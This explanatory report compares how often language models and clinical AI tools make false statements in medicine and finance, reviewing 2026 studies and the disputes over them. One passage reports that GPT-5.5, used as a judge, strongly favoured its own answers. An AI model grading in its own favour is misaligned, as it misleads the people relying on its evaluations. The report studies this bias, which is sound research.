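Even among open models, the choice of training text can greatly affect how often a model makes false statements. Li and colleagues compared Galactica, which Meta trained largely on scientific text, with Falcon 40B, which was trained mostly on web pages. In biomedicine, Galactica made false statements in 52% of its responses and Falcon in 53%, although Galactica was smaller. In finance, Galactica did so in 59% of its responses and Falcon in 40%. The models' makers also cleaned their data differently, so the choice of text may not explain the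 whole difference.

#### Later training

Training after pretraining also affects how often a model makes false statements, and it is expensive to do well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same open model, LLaMA 7B, on different sets of instructions, so its size and openness stayed constant. In biomedicine, the share of responses with a false statement ranged from 73% after training on narrowly defined tasks to 57% after training on a set without the easiest and hardest examples. In finance, the best set lowered the share only from 70% to 63%. Each field had only about 200 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

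Open models can also learn to guess less. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the open model MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third-lowest guess rate, at 25%. Jackson and colleagues also found a low guess rate for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. It scored higher on their index than the newer open model Kimi K2 Thinking and the closed model Grok 4 Fast. Anyone with the weights can train an open model further to abstain, whereas users of a closed model have only the options its maker offers.

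#### The service around the model

A closed model is offered as a service that may do more than run one set of weights. The service may search the web, but AA-Omniscience tests models without search, so search can't explain differences on that benchmark. The service may also use a second model. Artificial Analysis lists one entry as Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that the older model answers some of the questions.

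People who run an open model themselves often compress it to save memory, storing each weight with fewer digits. Li and colleagues found that this made hallucinations considerably more common. A hospital that runs a compressed model on its own computers may therefore get worse answers than the model's published scores suggest.

### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

In early 2026, the open Chinese model GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index then in use, while the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57, according to The Decoder. The index combined ten tests of general ability, so these scores don't show how often either model hallucinated.

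By November, the best Chinese model listed was about 40 points behind the leader in a ranking by Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,526 points and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 1,487. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer Kimi K3's answer to Gemini's about 44% of the time. The article doesn't specify which models are open, so this is only a rough guide to how far open models trail.

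Translating the ranking into a lag in months is even harder. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was still in the top eight, which suggests that the Chinese models were at least nine months behind. But the newer Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 27th, below Kimi K3. Users evidently don't always vote for the more advanced model, and those who don't know the subject can vote for a fluent false answer.

The order can reverse when the model has documents to work from. In Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, which supplies the source files, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,678 in October and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,609. Knowing fewer rare facts should be less of a handicap in such work. But the test also rewards analysis and presentation, which may explain Kimi's higher score.

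None of these rankings measures hallucination in medicine or finance, and none compares models of equal size. Google and OpenAI both release open and closed models. If they published the sizes of their closed models, outsiders could compare open and closed models of similar size and age from the same company.

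## Whether looking up sources closes the gap

A model that never learned the dose of a rare drug can still give it correctly if software finds the dose in a reference work and adds the passage to the model's input. This process, called retrieval, could make up for much of what small, old or open models don't know, and the makers of clinical tools rely on it.

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether such tools beat general models. One, in Nature Medicine, found that three general models gave better answers than two clinical tools. Three other studies found that clinical tools or medical models did better. All four mainly measured how good or safe the advice was, and none showed that one kind of system hallucinates less than the other.

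### How retrieval works and where it fails

Most systems follow the same steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them by their words, their meaning or both.
2. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a search and ranks the passages by how well they match.
3. It places the top few passages in the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training, often with links.

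The search can miss the right passage, as it did for more than half of the single-document questions in the Fin-RATE test on company filings. GPT-4 Turbo with a search system also did poorly in the original 2023 FinanceBench study, giving a wrong answer or none to 81% of 150 sampled questions about public companies. That figure isn't a hallucination rate because it includes unanswered questions, and the model is long out of date.

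The search can also return irrelevant text that misleads the model. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) tested this by adding stray remarks to exam questions, such as a medical word used in its everyday sense or a mention of an unrelated illness. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. Neither retrieval nor medical fine-tuning removed the effect, and they sometimes made it worse.

Even when given the right passage, a model may repeat what it learned in training instead. If a new guideline halves a dose that appears in thousands of older documents, the model may give the old dose and link to the new guideline. It may also copy a mistake from the source, producing an answer that is faithful to the source but factually wrong, and the link makes the mistake look reliable. A model can also read a sound guideline correctly but apply it to the wrong patient, such as using an adult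 guideline for a child.

A short calculation shows how far retrieval could narrow the gap between two models. Say that a small model answers 50% of a set of questions wrongly from memory and a large one 20%. The search finds the right passage for 80% of the questions, and with that passage both models err 5% of the time. On the remaining questions they do as well as before. Then

- small model: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% wrong
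- large model: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% wrong

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6. But this assumes that small models read passages as well as large ones, which they often don't, and that irrelevant passages do no harm. Suppose the search finds relevant passages only 40% of the time, and the small model errs on 5% of questions when it has them and 80% when the passages are irrelevant. It then gets 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 80% = 50% of questions wrong, the same as with no search.

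### Three general models against two clinical tools

Vishwanath and colleagues first posted their comparison in December 2025, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the general models. The version that Nature Medicine published on 12 June 2026 has newer ones: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The clinical tools are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the assistant of a reference service for doctors. The study has three parts:

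- MedQA: 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- HealthBench: 500 prompts from a collection that OpenAI published. Physicians wrote criteria for a good response to each prompt, and in this study three language models voted on whether each response met them.
- Real queries: 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had typed into the group's own GPT service while at work.

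Twelve US physicians scored the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. Three of them rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and marked any harmful content or hallucination. This part also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a report for the German news site heise, gives the scores:

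| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models outperformed the clinical tools in every part of the evaluation, though on MedQA Claude Opus 4.6 answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. On the real queries, all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which did about as well as Google's free summary.

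According to the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the article, the general models could search the web in every run, so the study doesn't compare models with and without retrieval. It compares general models that search the open web with products that search selected medical sources and may also contain weaker models. The products' makers don't disclose how they work, so Vishwanath and colleagues could only guess why the products scored lower. They suggest that larger training collections and faster development matter more than specialisation for some tasks.

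### Why this is a gap in quality

The physicians' marks for hallucination did not differ significantly between the six systems (p = 0.42), nor did their marks for harmful content (p = 0.55). But with 100 questions, the study could only have detected a large difference, so the systems may still hallucinate at different rates. If one system invented something in 1 of its 100 answers and another in 5, the difference wouldn't be significant on a standard test.

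The agreement between the raters is little evidence that their ratings are reliable. Their agreement score of 0.95 for marking hallucinations means that two raters agreed on about 97.5% of answers. Two people who each marked one answer in 80 at random would agree just as often, because both would leave nearly every answer unmarked. On the four quality scales, the raters' scores were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

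When a reviewer asked what kinds of mistakes the systems had made, Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the 101 notes that raters had attached to low scores. Refusals were left out, and one note could fall under several headings. The main ones were:

| System | Factual error | Hallucination or unsupported claim | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
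| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Google AI Overview | 7 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

The first two columns belong together, because a factual error presented as fact is also a hallucination. They contain 8 entries for the three general models (about 3 per 100 answers) and 9 for the two clinical tools (about 4.5 per 100). The clinical tools may hallucinate more often, but the counts are very small, the notes were optional, and the team chose the headings after reading the notes.

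Most of OpenEvidence's entries concern missing content or poor organisation. It also had the lowest clarity score, 2.84, from which Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that it communicated badly but did not lack knowledge. The notes only partly support this, because an answer that leaves out a safety warning may come from a search that missed the relevant paper.

Refusals may be another cause of UpToDate's low score. It refused 19% of the real queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. If the raters gave each refusal the lowest score, 1, then UpToDate's remaining answers averaged (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68, about the same as the general models' answers. Under that scoring, a tool would lose quality points for declining to answer when its library has no good source, even though declining prevents hallucination.

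Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that general models get higher overall ratings because they write more fluently and conversationally. Fluency helps a busy doctor, but it doesn't show that a statement is true.

### The objections and the replies

Both companies criticised the study, and OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract it and apologise. The two anonymous reviewers had raised several of the same problems before publication.

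#### Questions that the models may have seen

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions, and even the answers, may have been in the general models' training data. One reviewer added that newer models have had more chances to be trained on them, which favours companies that update often. Vishwanath and colleagues could not rule this out. They responded by adding the 100 real queries, which had never been public.

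This answers the objection well but creates another problem. The team released its scoring guide but only a sample of the questions, and UpToDate complained that nobody can reproduce the result.

MedQA is no longer useful for ranking the best systems, whether or not they have been exposed to its questions. TechTarget reports OpenEvidence's own results for a newer model, which answered all 660 questions correctly. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, so at most six questions separated the four models.

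#### OpenAI's test and model judges

In the first version of their study, Vishwanath and colleagues used an OpenAI model to grade answers to OpenAI's HealthBench, and another OpenAI model came first. The reviewer who objected most strongly saw a risk that the test, the grader and the winning model all reflected the same idea of a good answer. Vishwanath and colleagues then replaced the single grader with a vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general models being tested, so each helped grade its own answers.

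The reviewer called this a reasonable fix that left some of the circularity, and asked the team to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence. The team agreed, and the article now describes HealthBench as supplementary. So the 14-point HealthBench gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenEvidence in the table above shouldn't count for much without the result on the real queries.

#### Browser access and older answers

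The researchers sent questions to the general models through a programming interface (API) with fixed settings. They typed the questions for the clinical tools into a web page, where hidden instructions or length limits could have affected the answers. They replied to this concern that the tools had no public API and that a doctor would see the same web page.

Later evidence suggests that the difference may matter. In *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice revised in July 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested several clinical products both by hand and through an API. The manual results were worse in every case where they had both. However, they ran most of the manual tests earlier, so the products may have improved in between.

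The team also questioned the systems at different times for MedQA and HealthBench. The *Peer Review File* dates all the general models' answers to February 2026, but OpenEvidence's answers on these benchmarks date from September 2025 and UpToDate's from November. The tested version of GPT-5.2 dates from December, so it didn't exist when the team questioned either tool. For the real queries, which used human raters, the team questioned all the systems in February, so that part of the study is again the fairest in this respect.

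#### Conclusions about specialisation

The first version also compared clinical tools with general models as groups. After a reviewer pointed out that two tools and three models are too few for that, the team removed every grouped analysis. The team also dropped a prediction that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial, and limited its claim for the general models to particular tasks.

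#### The alleged conflict of interest

OpenEvidence says that the researchers had asked for API access to power their own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require.

The raters didn't know which system wrote which answer, so a grudge could hardly have affected their scores directly, but it could have affected the choice of tests and questions. Publishing all 100 queries and answers would let others check that.

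### The study in which OpenEvidence came first

Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. The main set has 620 questions that US physicians typed into OpenEvidence during one week, lightly reworded to protect privacy.

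In all, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialty. For each of five qualities, they chose the better answer or called the two about equal. The main measure is

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins as often as it loses scores zero. These are the results for three of the qualities, in percentage points:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Completeness |
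|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence also led on the quality of its sources and on how easily a reader could verify the answer. But the accuracy results don't give any system's hallucination rate, because a physician may prefer one answer even when both contain false statements or neither does. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is enough time to form an impression of two long answers but hardly enough to check their claims.

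Longer answers tended to win, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. But length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence still scored +17.2 on accuracy when its answer was shorter, while all the general models scored below −20 when theirs were.

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, emailed 12,000 physicians, and paid the 1.2% who completed the survey. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. About half of the raters had an OpenEvidence account. Those with accounts favoured it more on accuracy (+33.8) than the others did (+22.6), so familiarity may have helped, but it doesn't account for the whole lead.

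#### Whose users asked the questions

General models performed best on the real queries that Vishwanath and colleagues took from clinicians using GPT, while OpenEvidence performed best on those that Feng and colleagues took from its own users. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of the senior researchers on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors divide their questions the same way, each study tested its best performer on the kind of question doctors already bring to it.

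That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about HealthBench. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 of its questions, and OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14 points. In the Nature Medicine study, it trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points out of 100. OpenEvidence had nine months to improve between the two tests. The judging also differed, since the Nature Medicine study used models to apply a list of criteria instead of having physicians compare answers.

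Feng and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a judge's ranking and the physicians' ranking averaged −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. It was −0.07 for all three combined, so using a panel didn't solve the problem. However, the model judges generally ranked OpenEvidence best, as the physicians did, so using models as judges doesn't automatically put a clinical tool last.

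### Harmful advice in the NOHARM test

NOHARM tests what could happen to a patient if a doctor followed a system's advice. Wu and colleagues took 100 real cases in which a physician at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants with altered details. For each case, specialists rated the possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. A system can do harm by recommending a bad action or leaving out a necessary one.

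In the first version, from December 2025, a specialised system led the best general model by only a very narrow margin, as one of the Nature Medicine reviewers noted. The July 2026 revision includes four clinical tools with retrieval, and its result is clearer. As a group, these tools did better than the four strongest general models under every type of instruction the team tried. Across the systems, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

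The lead depended partly on the instructions. When Wu and colleagues prompted the systems to give complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. Irrelevant changes to a case made every system less accurate, but affected the clinical tools less.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a system can improve greatly on NOHARM without making fewer false statements. A harmful recommendation isn't necessarily a hallucination, because an answer can describe an antibiotic accurately and still recommend it to someone who doesn't need it. An invented study wouldn't lower the system's score if the advice it supported was sound.

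Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools, but two of the companies claimed first place. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) claimed it for Doximity, a network for physicians that also sells an AI assistant. Two weeks later, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claimed it for AMBOSS, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence's chief executive disputed Doximity's score, arguing that a sound study wouldn't let an AI with a perfect memory retake the test.

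Wu and colleagues checked whether exposure to the questions would show up in the scores. They published some of the cases and kept the rest private, then trained one model on the public cases and gave another the public answers in its input. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and no system in the main test showed that pattern. This is stronger protection against contamination than arguing that the questions were probably never online.

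The same project included a randomised study of 101 physicians, which matters because doctors are supposed to check what these systems write. The physicians made better plans with AI assistance than with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them. Even with that assistance, they scored below many of the systems working alone.

### Knowing the guideline and using it

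*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems in Chinese on 1,536 items. Physicians linked each medical claim in the scoring criteria to a passage in a guideline or textbook. A system's score is the share of points it earned, with no points for any item in which it made a safety-critical error.

| System | Guideline questions | Described cases | Laboratory reports |
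|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | near maximum | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | near maximum | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| Kimi K3 (general) | near maximum | 0.442 | 0.345 |

All ten systems answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain their low scores on the other two parts. The described cases stated the clinical question and supplied the facts needed to answer it. The laboratory reports were complete, including irrelevant results, and did not name the problem, so a system had to recognise it first.

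Retrieval is limited because software can search for a guideline on liver scarring only after someone or something has noticed that the blood results point to it. On the laboratory reports, the systems earned an average of 77% of the points for picking out the important findings, 37% for applying the right rule to the patient, and only 17% for stating the rule and naming a source. The last score is low partly because the instructions never asked for sources and most of the expected ones were Chinese.

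OpenEvidence, a tool built around medical literature, had the best score for applying evidence (70%) but came only seventh on the described cases. The two medical systems ranked first and second overall, with OpenEvidence barely ahead of Kimi K3 (0.449 against 0.446). Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising about medical systems from two examples. They questioned OpenEvidence through its web page and didn't test the general models with retrieval.

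### Separating the search from the model

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of retrieval. A clinical tool differs from a general model in its document collection, search software, instructions and underlying model, and any of these could explain a difference in scores. The MedHallu test came closer by running the same models with and without the source text, but it supplied the right text, so it did not test whether a search would find it.

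A matched comparison would put the same questions to one model three times: without sources, with open web search, and with a selected medical library. Reviewers would check whether each statement is true and whether the passages the model received support it. That would show whether a false statement came from a missing passage, a bad source or a misreading. Running the test on both a small and a large model would also show how much retrieval narrows the gap between them.
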